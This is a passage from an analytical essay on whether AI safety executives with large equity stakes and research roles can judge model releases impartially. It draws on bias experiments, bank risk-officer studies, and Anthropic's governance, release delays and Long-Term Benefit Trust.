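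The effect on the auditors was modest, about one decision in 12, and both groups rejected most of the accounts. When the auditors gave their own figures for the accounts, the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance. But they had reason to be on guard, since their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. They also had no real client to please. A safety executive with a real company to protect could be more biased than they were.

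### Clear tests and judgment calls

Some rules are clear enough to leave almost no room for bias in judging whether they were broken, but the people who wrote them can still loosen them. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy. Anyone with the two dates would have reached the same count, whether or not they owned shares. In the same update, the company extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests of lower quality.

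The February 2026 decision about Claude Opus 4.6 was a very different kind of judgment, resting on assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had reached the top of most of its automated tests. The most important question was whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

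The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. The survey was framed as a way to rule the threshold out, and its questions covered abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge people toward underrating the model.

Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It did not contact the employees who gave reassuring answers, though some of them might also have misunderstood the question. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR (2026) objected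 that this counted a missing answer as a no.

Rechecking only the unwelcome answers is the double standard that motivated reasoning would produce, but a busy team might do the same without any bias, because odd answers seem to need explaining. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Nothing in the review connects the survey's flaws to anyone's shares or research duties. The episode does show that a judgment of this kind can involve many small choices, and that several of them can favor the same conclusion without anyone lying.

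An experiment on forensic experts suggests that interests bias judgment more when experts have more discretion. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article about settling lawsuits, psychologists and psychiatrists who believe the prosecution hired them give the same offender higher risk scores than those who believe they work for the defense. In the original experiment, by the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues in 2013, the gap was larger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgment, but it remained on the more mechanical one. According to Martin's summary of the article by Bazerman and colleagues, research shows that even very little ambiguity is enough to bias judgment.

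A company could replace the survey with a fixed threshold, such as requiring extra safeguards once a model completes 80 of 100 set research tasks. The executive would then have less to decide, but the score might not measure how well the model does real research. A model could pass because it is good at short exercises and still be useless on a six-month project, or fail because the testers had set it up badly. Anthropic turned to a survey because its clearer tests had stopped being informative, and the same may happen to any fixed test as models improve.

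### From students to AI executives

None of these experiments measured how bias grows with the stake, so they don't show whether an Anthropic founder with around $20 billion at stake is far more biased than students with a few dollars at stake. The founder has also held the role for years, while the students held theirs for about an hour, but Spamann found no sign that bias grows with time. Students who had learned their role five days ahead were no more biased than those who had learned it in class. The comparison is rough because the students who learned their role early took the course in a different semester and read longer materials.

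Real stakes seem to make the bias harder to remove. Listing weaknesses no longer helped when researchers tried the exercise on practicing lawyers predicting the results of their own cases. According to Stark and Milyavsky, the researchers suggested that deeper investment in a real case may increase resistance to the technique. This suggests that the bias would be harder to remove in executives than in students.

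Executives also have much stronger reasons to be right, since a wrong decision could ruin their reputation, destroy the company or kill people. These stakes may make them judge more carefully, but rewards for accuracy have done little to reduce bias in experiments. In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014), students in a simulated criminal case still favored their own side when offered €100 for correctly predicting the court's decision. Rewards make people try harder, which doesn't help much with a bias they can't see in themselves.

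The role of safety officer could create a bias toward caution. If playing the government's lawyer for half an hour makes a student more confident in the government's case, a year of responsibility for catastrophic risk might make an executive quicker to see danger. An executive with no other job would have only that bias, but one who also leads research has a second role that pulls in the opposite direction. None of these experiments tested people who held two opposing roles at once.

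Many safety executives have believed for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. People tend to read ambiguous evidence as support for what they already think, so this belief should make them take an ambiguous test result more seriously. But Anthropic's leaders also believe that the world is safer if careful developers stay at the frontier. That belief inclines them toward releasing a model, because falling behind seems dangerous for everyone. It also lets an executive see a decision that benefits the company as a sacrifice for the public.

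A reputation for caution is an interest too. Anthropic recruits staff, wins customers and gains influence with governments partly because people think it is careful. An executive who cares about that reputation has a reason to hold a model back when the public is watching, and perhaps to exaggerate how dangerous it is. They have much less reputational reason to be strict about internal use, which outsiders seldom see. Concern for the reputation could even make them less honest with themselves about whether an approved model was too dangerous, since admitting that it was would damage the reputation.

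The auditors are the best guide to close calls because they were professionals whose job was to judge, not to argue. They leaned toward the company they imagined working for, and an executive with much stronger ties to a company is unlikely to be immune. But we can't predict from the experiments how large the bias would be, and for a few executives with unusually strong fears about AI, it could favor caution.

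### What the public record shows

No public record shows that an executive's shares or research role changed a decision to release an AI model. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders can't distinguish a biased approval from an honest mistake or from a correct decision the executive would have made anyway.

Counting approvals would not settle whether a stake biases executives' decisions. Suppose a stake raised their approval rate from 21% to 29%, as the imagined client did for the auditors. A researcher would need about 450 decisions from executives with a stake, and as many from executives without one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No frontier developer makes nearly that many major releases.

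Records of how each decision developed could help show whether an executive's interests biased it. Dated drafts of a risk assessment could show whether its conclusions softened as a launch approached, and a log of repeated tests could show whether the team rechecked only the alarming results. If executives wrote down in advance which results would make them refuse a launch, a later reader could see whether they had changed those criteria. The reader would also need to know what each executive owned at the time and have the same records for models that the company delayed.

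A company could also use the design of the lawsuit experiment. It would give the same file to its executives and to equally expert people with no shares and no part in the research, and record both groups' risk estimates before either saw the other's. If the executives' estimates were consistently lower, that would be the most direct evidence of bias available, but it would not be conclusive, because the executives might know something reassuring that was missing from the file.

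Some of the necessary records already exist. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the risk assessment, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's list of what it received includes no record of what the chief executive and the RSO said to each other before they approved the report.

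## The case for giving the authority to senior insiders

The argument for a senior RSO is mainly about what would happen if the RSO and Anthropic's chief executive disagreed over whether to approve a Risk Report. A co-founder could tell whether the researchers had really dealt with an objection, and could keep saying no without much fear of losing the job. Outsiders don't know what the two say to each other before they approve a report.

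That advantage has several sources, and few of them require the person to own shares or lead research.

### What makes a refusal stick

A company can give formal authority to anyone. Anthropic could give a former nuclear regulator the same right of approval, because its policy requires only that the holder be a designated member of staff. But formal authority doesn't help if the staff won't accept its use, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman.

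The officer needs years of research experience to notice when a test was too easy, or when a change in training has made an old result unreliable, but doesn't need to be responsible for the model under review. A scientist who led training runs until last year would know most of what the current research head knows. That knowledge would go out of date quickly, so the company might have to appoint someone new every two or three years. An officer who planned to return to research afterwards would then have a reason to stay on good terms with future colleagues.

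A research head also hears about problems early, often in conversation before anyone has written a report. A company can give outsiders some of an insider's access by rule, though informal conversations are harder to arrange. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. However, junior researchers may not want to share their doubts with the person who decides on their promotion, so a research head may hear bad news late.

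Researchers whose launch has just been blocked also need to believe that whoever blocked it understood their work. That trust comes from a record of good judgment. A respected scientist with no shares, or one who had stopped leading projects, could have it. A newcomer would need a few years to earn it, and would probably also need to have blocked a few launches and turned out to be right.

A founder's greatest advantage may be that nobody can easily threaten them. Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank, when he warned its directors that it was growing too fast and selling too aggressively. The chief executive dismissed him in 2004, four years before the bank nearly collapsed. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that his replacement was a sales manager with no experience of managing risk. The bank denied that it had dismissed him for his warnings, and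 an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG supported the bank.

Moore would have been much safer if he had owned a large stake in HBOS. He would also have been safer with a fixed term that only independent directors could end, or with enough savings not to depend on his salary. The money that makes an officer hard to threaten doesn't have to be in the company's shares.

A safety executive might also need more than a veto. An officer who can refuse a launch can't necessarily move engineers onto the problem that caused the refusal, or give them computing power. Senior executives can do both. An independent officer could receive a guaranteed budget, but someone would still have to persuade the best researchers to work on safety instead of the next model.

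None of these powers strictly requires equity. Leading research helps executives gain knowledge and early information, but it also means they review their own work. Founders have unusual trust and security. The best argument for a founder is probably that they already have all of this. An independent officer could build up most of it, but that would take several years, and models improve within months.

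### Risk officers at banks

Banks offer some of the best evidence on whether rank matters, because the 2008 crisis tested many risk officers at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 large, listed US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. Four of the six parts of their index were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had a member with financial experience and whether it met more often than other banks' committees.

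Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in the share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and colleagues (2009) examined the quality of individual mortgages in the US market for risky home loans in *Financial Regulation and Securitization*. Lenders could more easily sell a low-paperwork loan if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost the same, so if loans just above the line default more often, the lender probably checked them less carefully because it expected to sell them. In a related 2010 study, the same researchers found that the easier-to-sell loans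 defaulted 10% to 25% more often. The 2009 study found less of this carelessness at lenders whose top risk manager received a larger share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives.

These results fit the claim that a low-ranking risk officer gets overruled, but they don't prove that promoting the officer made a bank safer. A cautious board might both lend carefully and pay its risk officer well. The risk officer's pay also rises relative to the chief executive's when the chief executive earns less, and a modestly paid chief executive may take fewer risks whatever the risk officer's rank. Following the same banks for years helps rule out the effects of differences that never change, such as a bank's region, but not the effect of a board that becomes more cautious and then promotes its risk officer.

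Even if rank did make the banks safer, the studies only weakly support giving the sign-off to a research head. A chief risk officer doesn't usually run the lending business, and Ellul and Yerramilli built their index to measure independence as well as strength. The closest match at a frontier developer would be a highly paid executive who isn't responsible for building models. The studies don't show whether that person should own shares, because senior bankers are usually paid partly in shares.

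### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows what can happen to safety work that depends on other people for resources. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to that amount and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests.

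OpenAI's promise to the team was smaller than it sounded, and hard to check. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had in mid-2023, and the company was buying much more. If the total doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 10% of it after one year and 5% after two. OpenAI could also have argued that it had until 2027 to provide most of that amount. But these ambiguities don't explain why the team was short of computing power for its current work.

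Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that May. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that safety had taken second place to products. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do. The company broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

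Leike was a respected safety researcher with an important title, but he didn't control the company's computing power. A more powerful executive might have got the team what it needed, though the team already had one in Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. He lost his board seat and much of his influence after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, and the team may have suffered as a result. If so, rank matters, but a founder can lose it within a week if it depends on getting along with the chief executive. The dispute was about research budgets, and there is no public evidence that it affected the approval of a particular model.

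### Three costly decisions at Anthropic

Defenders of Anthropic's arrangement can point to several occasions when its founders held back or restricted a model even though this put the company at a disadvantage. The three clearest cases differ in how much the decision depended on who was in charge.

#### Stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, a higher level of safeguards meant to stop people from using a model to make weapons capable of mass casualties and to stop sophisticated criminals from stealing it. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed them, according to *Activating ASL3 protections*. The company had started work on them earlier because it expected more capable models, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older standard.

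The safeguards used extra computing power and annoyed some customers. Their main component was a set of classifiers, which are programs that watch for dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an early version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. These figures may have been lower for the version Anthropic used in May. Holden Karnofsky, who advised the RSO on this work, says it also took effort from many departments with other priorities. The RSO met regularly with those departments and helped decide matters such as which customers could have exemptions, which would have been harder for a junior officer.

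Karnofsky also believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like its safety policy. Once Amodei and Kaplan accepted that the company could not show that the model was clearly below the danger threshold, the policy at the time required the stronger safeguards. So the decision is evidence for having a strict rule as well as for giving senior insiders the authority. An independent officer with the same rule and enough support could have made the same decision.

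The company relaxed another requirement on May 14, eight days before the release. ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who has access to the systems that run the models and tries to steal one. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article published on the day of the release, criticized the company for loosening its commitments. Anthropic might have had good reasons to think this kind of protection was unrealistic. But it's hard to count the stronger safeguards as a sacrifice without also considering that this change made the new standard easier to meet.

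#### The wait for Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of cyber defense partners could use them. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that cost the company commercially, and said the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months.

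There is no public figure for the lost sales, but Anthropic lost a lot of time. In October, it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's lead over GLM-5.3 in this skill lasted about eight months, and most customers couldn't buy the product for half of that time. American competitors may have caught up sooner.

The delay also protected the company, because a major attack traced to a new Claude model would have hurt its shareholders, and news that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions had substantial costs and doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act as it did, in ways the public may not see. An independent officer might well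 have delayed Mythos too, since the danger was specific and waiting a few months gave the company time to address it.

#### The delays of November 2026

Amodei's announcement on November 30 covered several distinct measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers. It had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it tested that model further. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

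*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei calls the pause a very substantial delay because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be about half of it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100, including several senior leaders.

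Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that smaller research projects are continuing during the delay and that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Customers can still use all the current models, including two that Anthropic released on November 9. The company will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, but Amodei wants a law that would require at least 60 days.

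Anthropic's training delay is the best example for defenders of senior insiders. Amodei said that no accident or security breach caused the delay, and he presented it as the company's own choice to meet a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). An officer who could only refuse a finished model could not have delayed its training, and would have struggled to move 100 engineers.

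Other motives were possible, however. The company had raised $81 billion from investors earlier that month, so it could easily afford six weeks. It was facing protests and criticism from former allies in AI safety, and Amodei was asking Congress for a law that would slow its competitors too. He has also written that candidates often join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so visible caution helps it recruit. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Even at the $83 offering price, that rise was worth about $1.4 billion to each founder, although other news could have contributed and nobody could have counted on the gain.

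Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the schedule changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would speak up if the delay were fake. That seems plausible with so many people moving jobs, and transferring them would be a lot of trouble just to create a false impression.

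#### Who made these decisions

Anthropic's chief executive and RSO had formal authority over releases, but in public Amodei has mostly said that "we" made the decisions, so outsiders don't know who proposed each one, who argued against it or what the board said. There is no public case in which the RSO stopped a release that the chief executive wanted.

The three decisions are evidence that a chief executive who worries about AI can hold models back. But a company has a powerful chief executive whoever signs off on safety. If Amodei favored caution each time, a less senior RSO with no shares could have agreed with him, with the same result. The argument for making a founder the RSO depends on a case in which the RSO and the chief executive disagreed and rank decided the outcome. Such a case could easily have stayed private.

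### The power to relax a promise

An executive who is hard to overrule on stopping a model is also hard to overrule on loosening a rule. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Kaplan, who as RSO shared the right to propose policy changes, told TIME that Anthropic stopping training would not help anyone, and that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company was moving away from tying itself to the mast.

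TIME reported that Anthropic's new policy still promised a delay if the company was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company's leaders would judge whether both conditions were met.

#### Karnofsky's defense

Karnofsky argues that the old promise was impossible to keep on a reasonable schedule. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might cross the next danger thresholds within two years. People understood the policy to require the company to then protect its models from theft by foreign governments. He saw no way to do that so soon except to stop developing AI, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either while others continued.

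Karnofsky also thinks the promise was distorting the company's safety work. It pressured people to write reassuring risk assessments, and it made staff spend time on a standard they had no hope of reaching instead of on improvements they could make. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and he counts the 2025 protections against misuse as a success of this kind.

He thinks a lone pause might even backfire, because other companies would treat it as an opportunity and policymakers might decide that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. He accepts that pausing could be right in some future situation, but doubts that anyone can describe that situation well enough in advance to make a binding promise about it.

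#### The critics' answer

Critics reply that the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. One of them says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy committed the company in advance, so that it couldn't back out later. Others say people chose jobs partly because they believed the promise. If the company can remove a promise once it gets in the way, a pause always depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

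Karnofsky answers that the approach always allowed for exceptions. When he helped METR develop the idea in 2023, METR suggested that companies could include a clause letting them continue if less careful competitors were catching up. A company using the clause would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities, and admit that its work was no longer safe. The critics, however, are complaining about Anthropic's own policy, which many readers took to be stricter. Karnofsky has said he wishes the original policy had not given so strong an impression of a one-sided promise.

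Critics also reject the idea that a careful company should keep up with careless ones for the sake of safety. They argue that a company is careful because of what it does, so one that moves as fast as its least careful competitor is no longer the careful one. Some were surprised that so few people in the debate mentioned money. Amodei stood to become far richer if Anthropic stayed competitive, and so did Karnofsky's wife. These financial interests are a reason to closely examine the argument for keeping up, but they don't make it wrong.

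#### Would an independent officer have kept the promise?

Someone with no shares could accept much of Karnofsky's case, because protecting a model from foreign governments takes years and stopping alone does little good if four other companies carry on. Anthropic also had to consult the financially independent Long-Term Benefit Trust about the change. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before Anthropic had its Mythos-class models, so it wasn't a sudden reaction to a valuable new product.

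An independent officer would have had less reason to accept the convenient belief that the world is safer when Anthropic stays at the frontier. Amodei has since written that setting a good example still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, falling a few months behind would be a drawback to weigh against the danger, and Anthropic could have promised a short pause instead of an unlimited one.

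An independent officer would most likely have disagreed about the timing. Anthropic could have kept the promise until a model triggered it, then announced that it was going ahead anyway and explained why. Karnofsky considered waiting and says it would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because the old requirements were already interfering with the safety teams' plans. A research leader would feel that problem every day, while an officer with no research to run might have cared more about keeping a rule that would force the company to explain itself when doing so was hardest.

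That officer might still have lost, since Anthropic's leaders believed the old policy was harmful and could have persuaded the board over the officer's objection or found another officer. But the board would at least have heard the objection from someone who was neither a founder nor a head of research.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next training run, partly to improve the security of its models, which was one of the problems that had made the old promise so hard to keep. Defenders can say that the founders delayed voluntarily, even though they had refused to promise to do so. But under the old policy, a pause would have lasted until the company could show it had the required safeguards. The current delay ends in January unless Anthropic's leaders decide they aren't satisfied.

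## Checks by boards, trusts and outside reviewers

Anthropic's leaders plan to start their delayed training run in January. Anyone who wanted to stop them because the company's security was still inadequate would need the power to reverse their decision and access to the evidence in time to act on it. To correct for the executives' own interests, that person should also have no similar stake in the decision. Few people who oversee frontier developers meet all three conditions.

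### Anthropic's five classes of shares

At most companies, whoever owns the most shares has the most control. Anthropic has separated the two by issuing five classes of shares, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains:

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
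| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The Class T share gives the trust its power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while still letting investors profit. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former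 chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

None of the four is an AI safety researcher. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members could spot a weak argument in a Risk Report but would probably need an expert to tell them that a test had been too easy.

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a trustee could still have a reason to care about its share price. The founders have promised to give away most of their shares to causes they haven't yet chosen, and Shah's charity, which works in a field that large donors often support, might receive a gift. His interest would still be far weaker than that of an executive with a $20 billion stake.

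The Class F share belongs to a company whose members include both of the people who approve Anthropic's models. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast its votes, and if they can't agree, the votes follow those of the public shareholders. A founder could give away 98% of their own shares and still have the same say. The Class F share disappears only after the company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them would be a majority and could decide most shareholder votes.

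The founders can use this share to choose any directors except the trust's, so Kaplan has one of seven votes on some of the directors who oversee his work as RSO.

### Who could remove the RSO or stop a release

Amodei can probably replace Kaplan as RSO at any time. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how a corporation usually works: the board chooses and oversees the leaders, especially the chief executive, and the leaders hire and manage everyone else. Anthropic's safety policy makes no exception for the RSO. If Amodei did replace him, Kaplan would keep his shares and his vote among the founders, so he would still have more influence than most people who are removed from a position.

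If Amodei and Kaplan agree on a release, only the board can overrule them. They have to ask it first only if their case depends heavily on the risk from rivals. Otherwise, the directors would have to step in on their own initiative. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions.

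Dario Amodei is a director of Anthropic, and his sister Daniela chairs the board. She also sits on the nominations and corporate governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that job, but it exempts companies where one holder controls the election of the board. At Anthropic that holder is the trust, so the trust's power allows a founder to sit on the committee.

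The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither helps to build Anthropic's models, so they don't have Kaplan's problem of reviewing his own work. The trust's requirement of financial independence applies to its trustees but not to the directors they elect. Listed companies commonly pay their directors partly in shares.

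#### Counting the votes

Anthropic's trust can elect four of the company's seven directors. If the other three support the chief executive, all four have to agree to outvote them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed a majority of the board, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the LessWrong writer loops (2026). The board then had three directors from the trust and three others, so the trust's appointees no longer held a majority.

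At that time the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Amodei would presumably have had a conflict in a vote to dismiss him, but a tied motion would have failed anyway. A vote to block a model is more worrying, because under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when the board weighs profit against the public good. The law defines a conflict much more narrowly than Thompson does. So three directors could have objected to a model and lost to the casting vote of one of the two people who had approved it.

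The tie rule may have changed when Anthropic went public. But a full board would matter more than a better tie rule, and the trustees can fill an empty seat themselves.

#### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's trustees can't order anyone to stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by advising it and choosing directors.

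Suppose the two executives approve a model on Monday and plan to launch it on Thursday. The trustees would have to read the report, agree that the launch was a mistake and persuade the directors to block it. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to find replacements, who would need to understand the evidence and vote. The trustees could hardly do all this in three days, but they would have a fair chance if the launch were six weeks away.

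A late decision is still useful, because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents and can withdraw them from customers. But it can't undo an attack already carried out with a model's help, or recover a stolen copy. The trustees get more time to consider some steps. Before the offering, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops presumes this was meant to let the trust act through its directors.

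Shareholders have a slower remedy. Delaware allows anyone who owns at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's stock to sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public good. But courts give directors wide discretion over that balance, and a lawsuit takes months. People who own no shares can't bring this kind of suit, even if a model might endanger them.

### How founders and employees could override the trust

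After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders seem to need the employees' support because their 50.1% of the general vote doesn't apply to the trust's directors. The employees' Class E shares exist for a few special matters like this one.

Investors had a similar power before the offering. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could end the trust. In October, loops found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which let the trust's special share convert to ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

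An override could matter most in a dispute over a dangerous model. Suppose the trustees replace two directors, and the new board orders Amodei to withdraw a model. The founders might then ask employees to help them override the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave within days of Altman's dismissal. A vote among them to overrule the board might have passed even if it had required 90% support.

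Anthropic's employees would also have a financial stake in the vote, because they hold shares and options, but they would not necessarily side with the founders. Many joined because they were worried about AI, and at least 200 employees can read the full Risk Reports. If the founders wanted to weaken the trust so that they could release a model, skeptical employees could refuse to help.

There is a reasonable case for letting someone override the trustees, since the company would need a way to correct a serious mistake. The trustees elect their own successors and answer to no voters, and Frazier called the choice of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". But founders and employees have the most to gain personally from a release. An override that also needed approval from an outside body, such as a court, would protect against reckless trustees without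 leaving the decision to founders and employees alone.

### Complaints about the RSO

An employee who thinks the RSO has broken the safety policy needs to be able to tell someone else. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, staff could report possible violations anonymously to the RSO. Anthropic promised a separate way to send reports about the RSO's own conduct to one or more directors. The RSO also kept the board informed about substantial cases and trends.

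The current policy gives employees more choice by letting them report to the RSO or to at least one executive who doesn't work under the RSO. If a report is about the RSO, at least one of the people who can receive it must be a director. Anthropic has also promised the board quarterly updates on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a violation that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. The February 2026 rewrite probably introduced these changes, since the change logs for later versions don't list them.

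This is a clear improvement, because a complaint no longer has to start with the person it accuses or someone who works for them. But the director who receives it could be Dario Amodei or his sister, and he approves models together with the RSO. There is also no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic could fix both problems by sending complaints about the RSO or the chief executive to a director the trust elected.

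California's SB 53 provides a limited check. A large frontier developer must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with its officers and directors every quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

Violations of a policy that relies on judgment are also harder to show. An employee might think the RSO was far too optimistic about a model, even though the RSO followed every step. Version 2.2 promised staff a way to raise any issue connected with the policy, including the overall level of risk. The current version makes no such general promise, but employees can criticize a draft Risk Report, and the directors and trustees receive their comments.

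### Rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic is much stricter about the people who review its Risk Reports than about the people who approve them. Its ban on financial interests covers the reviewing organization, the reviewers and everyone above them in the chain of command, and none of these people may have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic. The financial ban does not apply to Amodei and Kaplan, who approve the reports and whose financial interests in Anthropic would disqualify them as reviewers.

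A stricter rule for reviewers makes some sense, because they mainly contribute independence, while the executives contribute authority and knowledge. The rule also shows that Anthropic understands how shares and family ties can affect a judgment about its models. The company therefore can't easily argue that these interests matter for a reviewer who comments publicly on a model but not for someone who decides whether to release it.

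The rules don't cover some weaker ties. A former colleague who hopes to work at Anthropic next year could qualify as a reviewer, and so could a close friend who lives elsewhere. Many organizations that test AI models are nonprofits, which may own no shares but could come to depend on donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees. Whether that dependence would count as a financial interest in the company is open to interpretation.

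Anthropic also wants reviewers who have good reasons to be candid. For example, it rules out teams that rely "entirely" on continued work with AI developers for their income and standing. That wording excludes very few organizations. It would allow a firm that earned 80% of its income from AI developers, though such a firm would think carefully before offending them.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 it has needed approval from the trust's trustees, which provides some protection against its choosing friendly reviewers. Reviewers must keep trade secrets and other confidential information to themselves, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. For the review, Anthropic may remove only what it must withhold for legal reasons.

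Since July, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each part has at least one reviewer. This lets a biologist review the sections on biological weapons and a security expert review those on theft. But assessing some dangers requires reading several parts together. One reviewer might accept a weak safeguard because the model seems well behaved, while another accepts thin evidence about its behavior because the safeguards seem strong. Unless someone reads both sections, nobody outside the company will notice that each argument depends on the other.

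About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. That reviewer could find a late test or a missing approval, but the review doesn't cover whether the decisions were right. The policy's rules on financial interests and personal relationships don't apply to this reviewer.

#### What published reviews have changed

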